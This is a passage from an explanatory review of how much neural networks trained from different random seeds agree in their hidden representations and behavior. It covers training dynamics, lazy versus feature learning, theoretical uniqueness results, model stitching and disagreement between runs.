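Transferring a specific direction in the residual stream between seeds takes more care. Suppose a researcher finds a direction w that separates positive from negative reviews in one model. If the seeds share no axes, w has no such meaning in another run. Two unrelated directions in a space of 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 1/√768 ≈ 0.04. The researcher would have to run the same texts through both models, find the rotation Q that best aligns their activations, and use Qw in the second model. A more flexible map might add little, since rotations fit Pythia's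 sentence vectors almost as well as regression does. This is a prediction, because the alignment studies did not transfer directions this way.

By default, a claim about one feedforward neuron should apply only to the model in which that neuron was found. The claim is more likely to hold in other models if the neuron has a simple role and the weights and activations typical of universal neurons.

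A simple and useful attention-head function is likely to recur across seeds at roughly the same depth, but not under the same head number. Heads in the middle layers agree least, so circuits that depend on them need checking in several seeds.

The effect of model size is largely unknown. The language models compared across seeds have at most a few hundred million parameters, far fewer than current systems. Larger models may agree more. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) reports that the predictions of small models diverged during training and never became similar again, while those of larger models did. Gurnee and colleagues consider the opposite possible for single neurons, because a smaller share recurred in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small. But the share was just as low in Pythia-160m, which is close to GPT-2 small in size, so something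 other than size may explain the difference.

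## How agreement between seeds changes during training

In the deeper layers of convolutional networks, agreement across seeds can rise sharply at the very start of training, then level off or fall. Whether training seems to increase or reduce agreement therefore depends partly on when measurements begin.

### Two sets of training curves

Mehrer and colleagues followed the last layer of their ten All-CNN-C networks, which differed only in starting weights, through 350 epochs of training on CIFAR-10. Representational consistency between the networks was highest after the first epoch, then fell before becoming fairly stable at about epoch 50. From then on, each network's representation stayed closer to its own earlier versions than to those of the other networks. The networks agreed more on class centroids than on individual images, even in the earliest epochs, but both kinds of agreement changed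 in a similar way during training.

Across epochs, consistency had a correlation of −0.91 with test accuracy, and Mehrer and colleagues concluded that training on the task increases individual differences. The correlation adds little to the curve of consistency over epochs, because the data points are epochs of the same runs. Any two quantities that move steadily in opposite directions over time correlate strongly and negatively, whether or not one affects the other.

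Kapoor and colleagues started earlier, with untrained networks, and computed Procrustes scores after each of the first ten epochs. In the later convolutional layers, most of the increase in scores came within the first epoch, well before accuracy leveled off. After that, the scores mostly held steady, although some fell slightly on CIFAR-100. Agreement in the earliest layers, which align well even with random weights, changed little and in some cases was lower after training than before.

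ResNet50 networks trained without class labels showed the same early rise. In vision transformers, agreement leveled off after the first epoch and stayed level through epoch 25, apart from an artifact in the class token's initial embedding.

Kapoor and colleagues compared sentence vectors from Pythia language models at three depths over 154 checkpoints. Agreement peaked after about 8 to 10 billion tokens of training text, then stayed level or declined slightly, while the models kept getting better at predicting text up to 300 billion tokens.

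### How far the two results conflict

Mehrer and colleagues took their first measurement at the end of the first epoch, when most of the rise that Kapoor and colleagues found would already be over. A curve that rises within the first epoch and then declines would fit both studies. The slight declines on CIFAR-100 and in Pythia also fit this pattern.

The studies still differ in how large the decline is, and there are several possible reasons:

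- **Measure.** Representational consistency is a squared correlation, which makes a decline look larger. If the correlation between two networks' distances fell from 0.95 to 0.66, consistency would fall from 0.90 to 0.44.
- **Layer.** Mehrer and colleagues followed the layer with the lowest final consistency in All-CNN-C. Kapoor and colleagues followed layers throughout each network.
- **Length of training.** The curves for convolutional networks in the later study end at epoch 10, while consistency in the earlier one kept changing until about epoch 50.

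The amount of training in an epoch also depends on the size of the dataset. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images and CIFAR-10 has 50,000, so one ImageNet epoch covers as many images as about 26 CIFAR-10 epochs. But this difference cannot explain the early rise, because the rise also appeared on CIFAR-100, which is the same size as CIFAR-10.

How much agreement can rise depends on where it starts, which also varies with the measure. Gröger and colleagues found that untrained vision networks of the same architecture already shared an average of 83 percent of each input's nearest neighbors. The speech encoders described earlier started with a CKA of about 0.98, so training could hardly have raised it. In the deeper half of Kapoor and colleagues' convolutional networks, the average Procrustes score started at about a sixth of its final value. The clearest test would be to save All-CNN-C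 networks before training and many times during the first epoch, then compute both measures at every layer.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude from the early rise that networks converge more because of shared input statistics and architecture than because of the final solution to the task. The timing alone is weak evidence for this, since the labels affect the weights from the first batch onward and accuracy also improves during the first epoch. The networks trained without labels are better evidence because they show that the rise does not require class labels, although their training objective is also a task. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their measures may miss subtle changes later in training.

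### Predictions of language models

The predictions of language models go through more distinct stages. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel compared five seeds at each of the five PolyPythias sizes. They measured output distributions, not hidden layers. For each position in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. If two models give token s the probabilities p(s) and q(s), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

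KL = Σ p(s) log(p(s)/q(s)),

which is zero when the two distributions are identical. The researchers averaged it over 4,662 tokens of text and found four phases.

| Training steps | Predictions across seeds | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | almost no change | very little; all tokens remain about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | quickly become more similar | how common each token is, regardless of context |
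| 256 to 2,000 | quickly become less similar | to use context |
| from 2,000 | slowly become more similar, at least in larger models | to make better use of long contexts |

Prediction error fell throughout, even while the models' predictions were diverging. To see how both can happen, suppose the true probabilities of four tokens are 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, and two models start by giving each token 0.25. One model moves to (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) and the other to (0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1). Each model's average error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct token, falls from 1.39 to 1.18, while the KL divergence between them rises from 0 to 0.44.

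In the last phase, larger models became similar again faster, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started. Predictions of frequent tokens and function words, such as "the," agreed well across seeds, but predictions of rare tokens ended up less similar than they had been before training. Fehlauer and colleagues also saw the last two phases in copies of BERT, which had no checkpoints available from the first 20,000 steps. They caution that the gradual increase in learning rate at the start of training may have affected the early phases.

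The small divergence between models' predictions before training does not show that their hidden layers are similar, because two models that assign about equal probability to every token have a KL divergence near zero whatever their hidden activations are. Agreement between sentence vectors peaked at roughly step 4,000 to 5,000, after the predictions had already diverged. The step estimate uses Pythia's training length of 300 billion tokens over 143,000 steps, or about 2.1 million tokens per step.

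### Starting weights and other randomness

Two networks that start from the same weights can end up about as different as two that start from different weights. Summers and Dinneen varied one source of randomness at a time in their 14-layer ResNets and computed CKA between runs at six layers. The scores were nearly the same whether the runs differed in starting weights, data order, augmentation or only tiny variations in graphics processor arithmetic. Scores differed far more between layers than between sources of randomness.

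In one experiment, changing a single first-layer weight by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows led to a ten-percentage-point difference in accuracy after three epochs. Among 100 fully trained copies with such changes, pairs disagreed on 10.6 percent of test images, compared with 10.7 percent for pairs with entirely different starting weights. In networks without a hidden layer, the same change had almost no effect.

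In Mehrer and colleagues' experiment, changing only the starting weights caused large differences between networks. Given the results above, a much smaller change might have caused differences nearly as large.

### When runs stop separating

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, looked for the point in training after which different training noise no longer separates two runs. They trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each with a different data order and augmentation. They then measured the error along the straight line between the copies' final weights. If it rose by less than two percentage points, they counted the network as stable from the step at which they had copied it.

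| Network | Dataset | Share of training before the network became stable |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

For every network except LeNet, copies that split before training were so far apart that the error between them rose to the level of random guessing. Copies that split later also had less time left to drift apart, but when Frankle and colleagues gave copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 a full-length training run after the split, the results hardly changed.

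*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) extends this test to networks with different starting weights. Copies of the same network remained linearly connected if they split after about five epochs. The reordering of units that aligned two fully trained networks also aligned copies that had split from them after that point. This suggests that each unit's role was largely fixed by then.

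Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed all training noise and disturbed one of two identical ResNet-20 networks once. Changing a single weight before training produced a clear rise in loss between the final networks. After only 0.5 percent of training, small disturbances had much less effect. Halfway through, only very large disturbances, equal to 10 percent of the scale of the starting weights, still separated the runs. Matching the units did not reduce the rise in loss, so the two networks were probably not just reorderings of each other.

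They also compared the output of the last residual block using angular CKA, which converts CKA into an angle that is zero for identical geometry. Earlier and larger disturbances led to larger angles. The angle was still above zero for networks with no rise in loss between them, so the percentages in the table do not show when hidden layers become the same.

Summers and Dinneen kept everything identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs and only then introduced randomness, but the final accuracies varied nearly as much as they did without the shared start. This seems to contradict the early stable points, since 50 epochs is 10 percent of training, well past the stable point for ResNet-20. A possible explanation is that networks connected by a low-error line can still classify individual images differently and vary in accuracy. Summers and Dinneen's study also differed from Frankle and colleagues'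 in design and training settings.

### Separating the two in transformers

Yang and Park combined ten initializations with ten data orders to separate their effects in small transformers for city geometry. A seed's original score on the new task did not predict how well its initialization did with other data orders (a correlation of −0.12) or how well its data order did with other initializations (0.02). They conclude that success depends on the combination. However, they trained each combination only once, and if a tiny disturbance can change these scores as much as a new data order does, the correlations would be near zero even if no combination were special.

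EleutherAI's Pythia-160m runs that supposedly differ only in initialization cannot settle the question either. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that the released runs have the same starting weights and data order as the original model, which makes them slightly disturbed reruns. Yet by the end of training, their weights were about as far from the original's as those of runs with a different data order. Tiny disturbances therefore also matter in a language model of this size, at least for the weights. Comparing these runs' hidden layers would measure sensitivity to such disturbances, not the effect of initialization.

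### Differences that outlast shared training

In the training-history experiment from *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu started both networks in each pair from the same weights. One learned the MNIST digits 0 to 4 for ten epochs and then 5 to 9, and the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, using the same batches in the same order.

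The difference score was 1 minus the average CKA of two hidden layers. In five pairs that Mutlu trained for longer, the score was 0.153 after 10,000 shared updates, 0.163 after 25,000 and 0.190 after 50,000, when the average accuracies were 98.5 and 98.3 percent. With so few pairs, the rise could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the networks were becoming more similar.

The score of 0.190 corresponds to an average CKA of 0.81. This is hard to interpret because Mutlu did not report scores for pairs with different starting weights and the same task order, but predictions allow a rough comparison. Summers and Dinneen's MNIST networks disagreed on 0.54 percent of test images when their starting weights differed, while Mutlu's pairs disagreed on 2.9 percent after 50,000 updates. Summers and Dinneen used a different, more accurate network (99.1 percent accuracy), but the gap suggests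 that reversing the task order had a larger effect than changing the seed usually does on MNIST.

The two networks in a pair held nearly the same information about the digits. New linear classifiers trained on one hidden layer of each, with 500 examples per digit, differed in accuracy by 0.09 percentage points on average. The difference in representation also appeared when one network saw upright digits first and the other saw rotated ones, so it did not depend on learning separate groups of digits.

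ReLU may be part of the cause, because it gives a unit no training signal for inputs that leave it at zero. Replacing it with LeakyReLU, which lets a small signal through, lowered the final score from 0.155 to 0.115 at a slightly lower learning rate. The score fell in all five pairs, but five pairs are too few to establish the cause.

### Lazy training and feature learning

How much of the starting point survives also depends on how far training changes a network's features. In lazy training, the weights move so little that the network stays close to a linear approximation around its starting weights w₀:

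f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀)

Here f is the network's output and ∇f is its sensitivity to each weight. The network fits the data by combining features that its random weights already provide, and its hidden layers barely change. In feature learning, also called rich training, the hidden layers change substantially.

A network with one hidden unit and two weights, a and b, has hidden activation bx and output abx, and the task requires ab = 1. If training takes very small steps, a² − b² keeps its initial value, which determines where the weights end up.

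| Starting weights (a, b) | Final weights (a, b) |
|---|---|
| (10, 0) | (10.0, 0.1) |
| (0, 10) | (0.1, 10.0) |
| (0.1, 0) | (1.0, 1.0) |
| (0, 0.1) | (1.0, 1.0) |

With large starting weights, each network stays near its own starting point. With small ones, both networks reach nearly the same solution.

In a wider linear layer with hidden activations h = Wx and output a · h, agreement between seeds should depend on the size of the starting weights. If they are very small, W approaches avᵀ, where v depends on the task. Every unit then responds to the same quantity, v · x, so CKA between seeds approaches 1. But the seed still determines the strength and sign of each unit's response, so units in the same position need not match. If the starting weights are large, W hardly changes, and CKA stays near the untrained baseline, which is close to 1 for wide layers and lower for narrow ones.

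Both regimes can therefore produce a high CKA score between two trained networks, but comparing trained networks with untrained ones can distinguish the regimes. Gröger and colleagues found that trained vision networks shared on average only 19 percent of nearest neighbors with untrained ones of the same family, while two untrained networks shared 83 percent. This is strong evidence against purely lazy training. The early rise in Procrustes scores also counts against it, because lazy training would have left those scores near their starting values.

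Feature learning need not make nonlinear networks trained from different seeds more similar, because a task can have several good solutions and small differences at the start may decide which one a network reaches. In the recurrent networks that Huang and colleagues studied, stronger feature learning made the dynamics more similar across seeds but the weights less similar.

Training may also shift from feature learning to a nearly lazy regime. Kwok and colleagues cite earlier work in which a linear approximation described training well after an unstable early phase. This shift would explain why Procrustes scores settle early and why Mehrer and colleagues' networks later stayed on separate paths. However, theories of deep linear networks describe the opposite order, with the lazy phase first. Kapoor and colleagues consider these theories useful but insufficient to explain alignment in nonlinear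 networks.

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence of how much the starting weights still affect a trained network. They trained nine-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 from starting weights at 25 different scales. With plain gradient descent, a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, test accuracy fell from 85.0 percent at the smallest scale to 58.6 percent at the largest, although all the networks fitted the training images almost perfectly. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 made little difference. With Adam, accuracy varied by only 4.3 points across scales. With a standard, well-tuned gradient descent setup, which included a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation, the variation disappeared.

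These experiments measured how scale affects accuracy, not how similar the hidden layers are. Two seeds with the same scale still give a network completely different initial weights, so a training method can remove the effect of scale without making the seeds agree. Das and colleagues found that Adam and weight decay both helped remove the effect of scale, but Kwok and colleagues found that both made training more sensitive to small disturbances at the start.

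## What the training task fixes and what it leaves free

A training objective measures only a network's outputs, so it constrains a hidden layer only as far as the outputs depend on that layer. Networks trained from different seeds should therefore agree on what the task requires, but may differ in everything else. This explains several of the differences described so far. However, low error alone fixes little about a hidden layer, so any close agreement between seeds needs a further cause.

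### Classes and individual images

A classifier usually turns its class scores into probabilities with softmax, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct class. Suppose two networks score two photographs of cats, with the scores in the order cat, dog, ship:

| Network | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 2, 0) | (8, 0, 2) | (8, 1, 1) |
| B | (8, 0, 2) | (8, 2, 0) | (8, 1, 1) |

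The loss is about 0.003 in all four cases, so minimizing it does not favor A's scores over B's. The networks' average scores across the two cat photographs are identical, but their scores for each photograph differ.

Mehrer and colleagues found a similar pattern in the last layer of All-CNN-C. With correlation distance, representational consistency between seeds was 0.44 for individual images and 0.88 for class centroids. With Euclidean distance, they were 0.74 and 0.95. To test whether averaging alone could raise consistency, the researchers also averaged images from randomly assigned groups. The 95 percent interval for these groups ran from 0.14 to 0.81, below the figure for real classes. When they compared only distances between images of the same class, consistency fell with depth about as much as it did for all images.

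A small part of the disagreement came from the distance measure. Subtracting the average activation pattern across all test images before computing correlation distances raised consistency slightly.

The objective explains why images within a class can be represented in different positions from seed to seed, but not why the class centroids agree so well. The loss treats all wrong classes alike, so it does not require cats to lie closer to dogs than to ships. Such patterns probably come from similarities among the training images, which are the same for every seed.

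The distinction between classes and images also affects CKA. *Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) compared vision models of different architectures and found that agreement on categories dominates CKA when the test images span many categories. Testing only on dog breeds exposed disagreements hidden by the broader set. The study did not compare seeds. The size of the effect also varies, since Kornblith and colleagues found similar CKA within and across classes in one convolutional design.

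### Dropout as an extra constraint

If the objective leaves too much of the representation free, an additional constraint during training might make networks from different seeds agree more. Mehrer and colleagues tested this with dropout, training ten All-CNN-C networks at each of nine rates from 0 to 0.8. In the last layer, consistency for individual images rose from 44 percent without dropout to 64.7 percent at a rate of 0.6. It reached 67.8 percent when they also used dropout during testing and averaged the distances over ten random samples.

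At a dropout rate of 0.8, consistency for individual images was lower than at 0.6. Centroid consistency also fell, from 0.88 without dropout to 0.74, so such heavy dropout disturbed even the arrangement of the classes.

Mehrer and colleagues suggest that moderate dropout works by packing the images of each class more tightly around a centroid that the networks already share. They found that clustering increased with the dropout rate, but tighter clusters can raise the score without making the networks agree on anything new. In the earlier four-input example, two networks shared only the separation between classes, and their CKA was 0.99. Doubling the spread within each class lowers CKA to 0.84, although the networks still share that same separation. The gain from dropout may therefore reflect little added agreement about individual images. Measuring consistency within each class at every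 dropout rate would show whether this is the case.

### One function, many hidden geometries

Linear networks show how much freedom a task can leave. A two-layer linear network computes W₂W₁x, and its hidden activations are W₁x. For any invertible matrix A,

W₂W₁ = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁).

The hidden activations change to AW₁x, but the second layer reverses the change, so every output stays the same. For example, a network might have to reproduce two uncorrelated inputs, a and b, that vary equally:

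| Network | Hidden activations | Output | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | (a, b) | (h₁, h₂) | 4 |
| a stretched | (3a, b/3) | (h₁/3, 3h₂) | 18.2 |
| b stretched | (a/3, 3b) | (3h₁, h₂/3) | 18.2 |

All three networks output (a, b) for every input. Yet linear CKA is only 0.72 between the balanced network and each stretched network, and 0.02 between the two stretched networks.

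*Not all solutions are created equal* describes every set of weights with which a two-layer linear network can reach the lowest possible training error, provided its hidden layer is wide enough. These solutions allow almost any hidden geometry. Requiring low error on new data doesn't narrow the choice, because that error also depends only on the product W₂W₁. The same is true of robustness to noise in the inputs. Noise with variance σ² adds an expected error of

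(σ²/2) ‖W₂W₁‖²,

which is the same however the two layers divide the work.

Two other conditions do select a single geometry. One is to make the weights as small as possible, by minimizing ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖². In the table, this picks the balanced network. The other is robustness to noise in the weights. Noise in W₁ passes through W₂, so large output weights amplify it, while noise in W₂ multiplies the hidden activations. With suitably scaled noise, the most robust networks minimize

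‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where X contains the training inputs.

Either condition fully determines the dot products between hidden activation patterns, so two seeds that satisfied the same condition would have a CKA of 1. Individual units could still differ, because rotating the hidden layer leaves the dot products unchanged. The two conditions produce different geometries unless the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally. In one example, a network learned the positions of items in a hierarchy. Robustness to weight noise produced a geometry that reflected the hierarchy, while minimizing the weights produced a mixture of the hierarchy and the similarities among the inputs.

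The researchers found similar freedom in ReLU networks. They trained a two-layer network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, then altered its hidden activations for 1,024 training images until they formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted class of every training image stayed the same. In another experiment, they took networks trained from eight different initializations, then rescaled units, duplicated them or added units with no outgoing weights. None of these changes affected the outputs, but most of the altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals with noise in the weights.

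These alterations are possible, but they don't show what ordinary training produces. Training from small starting weights favors small final weights in simple linear networks, as does weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Mehrer and colleagues still found large differences between deep nonlinear networks trained with a weak weight penalty, so the penalty was not enough to make them reach a single geometry.

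Networks might also agree because training selects a geometry that the loss does not require. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) solves a model in which a deep linear network forms part of a larger network. It attributes perfect alignment in this model to entropy maximization during training, not to any mechanism proposed earlier. *When representations align* develops a more general theory, in which sufficiently flexible networks learn in similar ways whatever their architecture. But deep layers of real networks often differ considerably between seeds, so the conditions for perfect alignment cannot fully hold there.

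### The contravariance principle

According to the contravariance principle, a harder task leaves fewer solutions for a network of a given size, so two networks that solve it should be more alike. Cao and Yamins proposed this informally, and Yamins and Nayebi have since proved theorems that make parts of it precise, mainly for networks with ReLU activations or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU.

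Under their weak–strong theorem, a match between whole layers can force individual units to match. The theorem assumes that a linear map, plus constants, turns one network's activations into the other's at two neighboring layers. ReLU makes a network's response bend wherever a unit switches on. Units that respond to a and b put the bends along the lines a = 0 and b = 0, while units that respond to a + b and a − b put them along the diagonals. A linear map applied after the ReLU cannot move the bends, so the next layers cannot match unless the units do.

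If d is the number of units in a layer, the theorem guarantees that

share of matched units ≥ m/d,

where m is the smallest number of units whose nonlinearity a network of that design must use in that layer to reach a given loss. If a layer has 100 units and the task requires the use of 60, at least 60 percent must match. Yamins and Nayebi use m as their measure of how hard the task is.

Their zippering theorem shows that if networks match at only one late layer, such as the output, their units also match in all the earlier layers it covers. The theorem requires the layers to be minimal, which rules out redundant units, and excludes certain special combinations of weights. These combinations would have zero probability if weights were drawn at random, but trained weights are not. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why training should lead to these exceptions, but leave the question open.

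Real networks match only approximately, so the theorem also has an approximate version. For an earlier layer with d units,

share of matched units ≥ 1 − e² · ΠL² / ((1 − θ)² d).

Here e is the mismatch at the late layer, θ is how closely two units must agree to count as matched (1 is a perfect match), and ΠL² is the product of the squares of the factors by which the mismatch can grow at each step backward. Suppose e = 0.1, θ = 0.9, d = 100 and every L is 2. The formula then guarantees that 96 percent of units match one layer back, 84 percent two layers back and 36 percent three layers back. It guarantees nothing four layers back. Yamins and Nayebi do not calculate these factors for real networks, so it is unclear how far back the guarantee would reach.

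### How well the theorems fit real networks

The zippering theorem assumes that two networks have nearly equivalent outputs, but networks can solve the same task without meeting that condition. Summers and Dinneen's networks were about equally accurate but disagreed on a tenth of the test images. The theorem supports one half of the contravariance principle, that networks computing nearly the same function must share units. It does not prove the other half, that a hard task forces networks to compute nearly the same function.

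Minimality is also doubtful. Li and colleagues' example of six face units in one network and five in another suggests redundancy, and switching off most of GPT-2's neurons reportedly hardly changed its predictions. Yamins and Nayebi reply that a network can have far more weights than it needs and still use most units in a layer. They note that larger models keep predicting better, which suggests that the added capacity is useful. They propose measuring m by removing units or retraining networks with narrower layers.

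Even a perfect match between units would not guarantee the same geometry. If two networks have the same two uncorrelated units but one network's first unit is three times as strong as the other's, their CKA is 0.78. A low CKA score therefore does not refute the theorems.

Some measurements fit the theory. Yamins and Nayebi reproduce a result by Thobani and colleagues, who compared AlexNet-like networks trained from different seeds. Linear maps between the networks worked much better before each layer's nonlinearity than after it, but worked well again before the next nonlinearity. This suggests that the weights between layers discard much of what is specific to one seed. Measured agreement can therefore depend on whether researchers record activations before or after the nonlinearity.

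Kapoor and colleagues object that most alignment appears in the first epoch, too early for the final solution to have caused it. The theorems apply to networks that already match closely at some layer and don't cover when the match should appear. But if similarity levels off while accuracy keeps rising, getting closer to the solution evidently doesn't keep making networks more alike. This counts against the simplest version of the principle, but not against the idea that the task shapes representations from the start.

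Kapoor and colleagues' failure to find shared axes in vision transformers is a weaker objection, because they looked in the residual stream, where Yamins and Nayebi's results for transformers predict none. Those results do predict matching units inside feedforward blocks and matching attention heads.

GPT-2's neurons are harder to reconcile with the theory. Few of them recur across seeds, even though they are in feedforward blocks and predicting the next token is a demanding task. The models may not be minimal or may not match closely enough for the theorems to apply, and Yamins and Nayebi expect their results to extend to GPT-2's activation function but do not prove it. But unless someone measures m and the mismatch between layers, the same explanations could be given for almost any low score.

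### Training on more tasks

If a single task leaves many solutions, adding tasks should remove some of them. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested this with small transformers that learned facts about 5,075 real cities. The seven tasks included calculating the distance between two cities and deciding whether two line segments between cities crossed. Each city had only an identification number, so a model had to infer the city's location from the answers.

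Models trained on one task varied substantially across three seeds, as measured by CKA, even when they were accurate. Training on more than one task reduced this variation. It also made models trained on entirely different tasks more alike, and average CKA in the later layers rose to about 0.85 for models trained on two or three tasks. The 0.85 figure comes from comparing models with different training data, so it does not measure agreement across seeds.

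A network trained on a task that requires only feature a, for example, can keep or discard feature b. If one network represents a and b equally and another represents only a, their CKA is 0.71. Adding a task that requires b means both networks must keep it, but they could still scale a and b by different amounts. More tasks therefore fix the information in a layer more directly than its geometry.

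Extra tasks can also help a model learn a task it could not learn alone. Park's models failed to learn the line-crossing task by itself but succeeded when it was combined with any other task. Park excluded this task from the averages and notes that the other single-task models reached high accuracy, so failed training does not explain their lower agreement. The experiment used only small models of one architecture, and it is unknown whether extra tasks increase agreement as much in large models trained on ordinary text.

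Park's results also weaken the argument from timing. The representations were essentially fixed after about the first 15 percent of training, while accuracy continued to improve, yet their geometry depended on which tasks the model had learned. The task can therefore strongly influence representations even when they align early. Harder tasks likewise made the dynamics of Huang and colleagues' recurrent networks more similar across seeds.

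### Joining the halves of two networks

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's hidden layer. Researchers connect the lower layers of network B to the upper layers of network A and train only a simple connecting layer, s, between them. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define the stitching penalty as

penalty = min over s of error(A's upper layers ∘ s ∘ B's lower layers) − error(A),

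where ∘ means that each part receives the output of the part to its right. For convolutional networks, s mixes channels at each position but cannot combine positions.

In one experiment, stitching together ResNet-18 networks that were trained on CIFAR-10 and differed only in initialization raised the error by at most about three percentage points, wherever they were connected. CKA between differently initialized networks varied much more and could be as low as 0. The increase in error was large when the lower layers came from an untrained network, especially for connections in later layers, so the connecting layer was not simply learning the task by itself.

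The linear example shows how a small stitching penalty can accompany a low CKA. The two stretched networks have a CKA of 0.02, but a connecting layer that divides the first activation by nine and multiplies the second by nine makes them fully compatible. Stitching can also leave out activations that the upper layers do not need, whereas CKA includes all of them. Bansal and colleagues concluded that successful networks learn nearly equivalent representations.

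Later work shows that this conclusion is too strong. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) connected layers at different depths of small ResNets. Accuracy could be high even when the layers were far apart, as long as the lower part ended at a later layer than the one it replaced. They suggest that the connecting layer produces activations that differ from those the upper layers normally receive but lead to similar outputs.

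Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, found that clustered random noise could be stitched successfully into networks trained on MNIST or ImageNet. If each cluster stands for one digit, a connecting layer can map it to activations that the upper layers classify as that digit. The noise contains no information about strokes or shapes, so a small stitching penalty may show only that both representations separate the same number of classes.

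Researchers have proposed stricter tests. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) compares ordinary stitching with direct matching, which trains the connecting layer to reproduce A's activations instead of minimizing the task's loss. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that ordinary stitching misses differences in what the two models ignore. For example, a network that relies on color and one that relies on shape might both supply enough information to classify the test images. The paper proposes testing compatibility in both directions and comparing predictions for each input, because two models with equal accuracy can make different mistakes.

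Stitching shows that simple linear transformations make the layers of networks that differ only in seed largely interchangeable in terms of average accuracy. It doesn't show that the layers contain the same information or that they handle each image the same way.

### Do the free differences affect behavior?

Image classifiers trained from different seeds often make different mistakes. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of ResNet18 networks on several image collections. Even when only their initialization differed, two networks disagreed on nearly as many test images as each misclassified. The error rate in those pairs was usually between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate.

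Jiang and colleagues explain this by calibration across seeds. Suppose 80 percent of training runs label each image in some group a cat, and the rest label it a dog. The runs are calibrated if 80 percent of these images really are cats. A randomly chosen run is then wrong with probability

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

Jiang and colleagues prove that if networks are calibrated, two runs disagree (one predicts cat and the other dog, for example) as often, on average, as a single run is wrong. They found that their networks were approximately calibrated, but they do not explain why training produces calibration.

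Networks that make different mistakes can still be equally good. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) examined 1,000 training runs on ImageNet. Accuracy on the standard test images varied about as much as it would if each run's errors on different images were independent, so a run's slightly higher score was mostly due to luck with that set of images.

Picard's results on CIFAR-10 fit this account. If those networks disagreed on 10.7 percent of images, as Summers and Dinneen's did, independent errors would produce a standard deviation of at most

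√(0.107 / (2 × 10,000)) ≈ 0.0023,

or 0.23 percentage points on 10,000 test images. Picard measured 0.23 points.

On images that differed systematically from the training data, however, the 1,000 ImageNet runs varied in accuracy by more than independent errors could explain, so some networks were better than others at handling the change. Kapoor and colleagues found that later layers also agree less on altered images. Differences that hardly affect accuracy on familiar images may therefore matter more on unfamiliar ones.

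Psychologists have also looked for stable differences between seeds. In *Large behavioral differences among deep neural networks that share the same architecture*, Fung, Ratan Murty and Rahnev (2025) trained networks to recognize objects, recognize digits and judge the orientation of striped patterns. On new images, some networks were reliably more accurate than others or consistently favored certain answers. Average image-by-image correlations between networks of the same design ranged from 0.203 to 0.836 across measures such as accuracy, confidence and reaction time.

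*Human-like individual differences emerge from random weight initializations in neural networks* compared networks that started from different random weights with 60 people in a digit recognition experiment. A network that resembled a person in accuracy, for example, also tended to resemble that person in confidence and response time. Using these resemblances improved predictions of individual people's responses.

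None of these results proves that differences in hidden geometry cause the differences in behavior. In the linear example, the geometry can change greatly without changing any output. For the ResNet18 networks in the ReSi benchmark, CKA was only weakly related to differences in predictions.

Yang and Park's experiment with city models provides more direct evidence, because changing the hidden activations themselves improved accuracy on a new task. A difference that the original task had left free therefore affected what the models could learn next.
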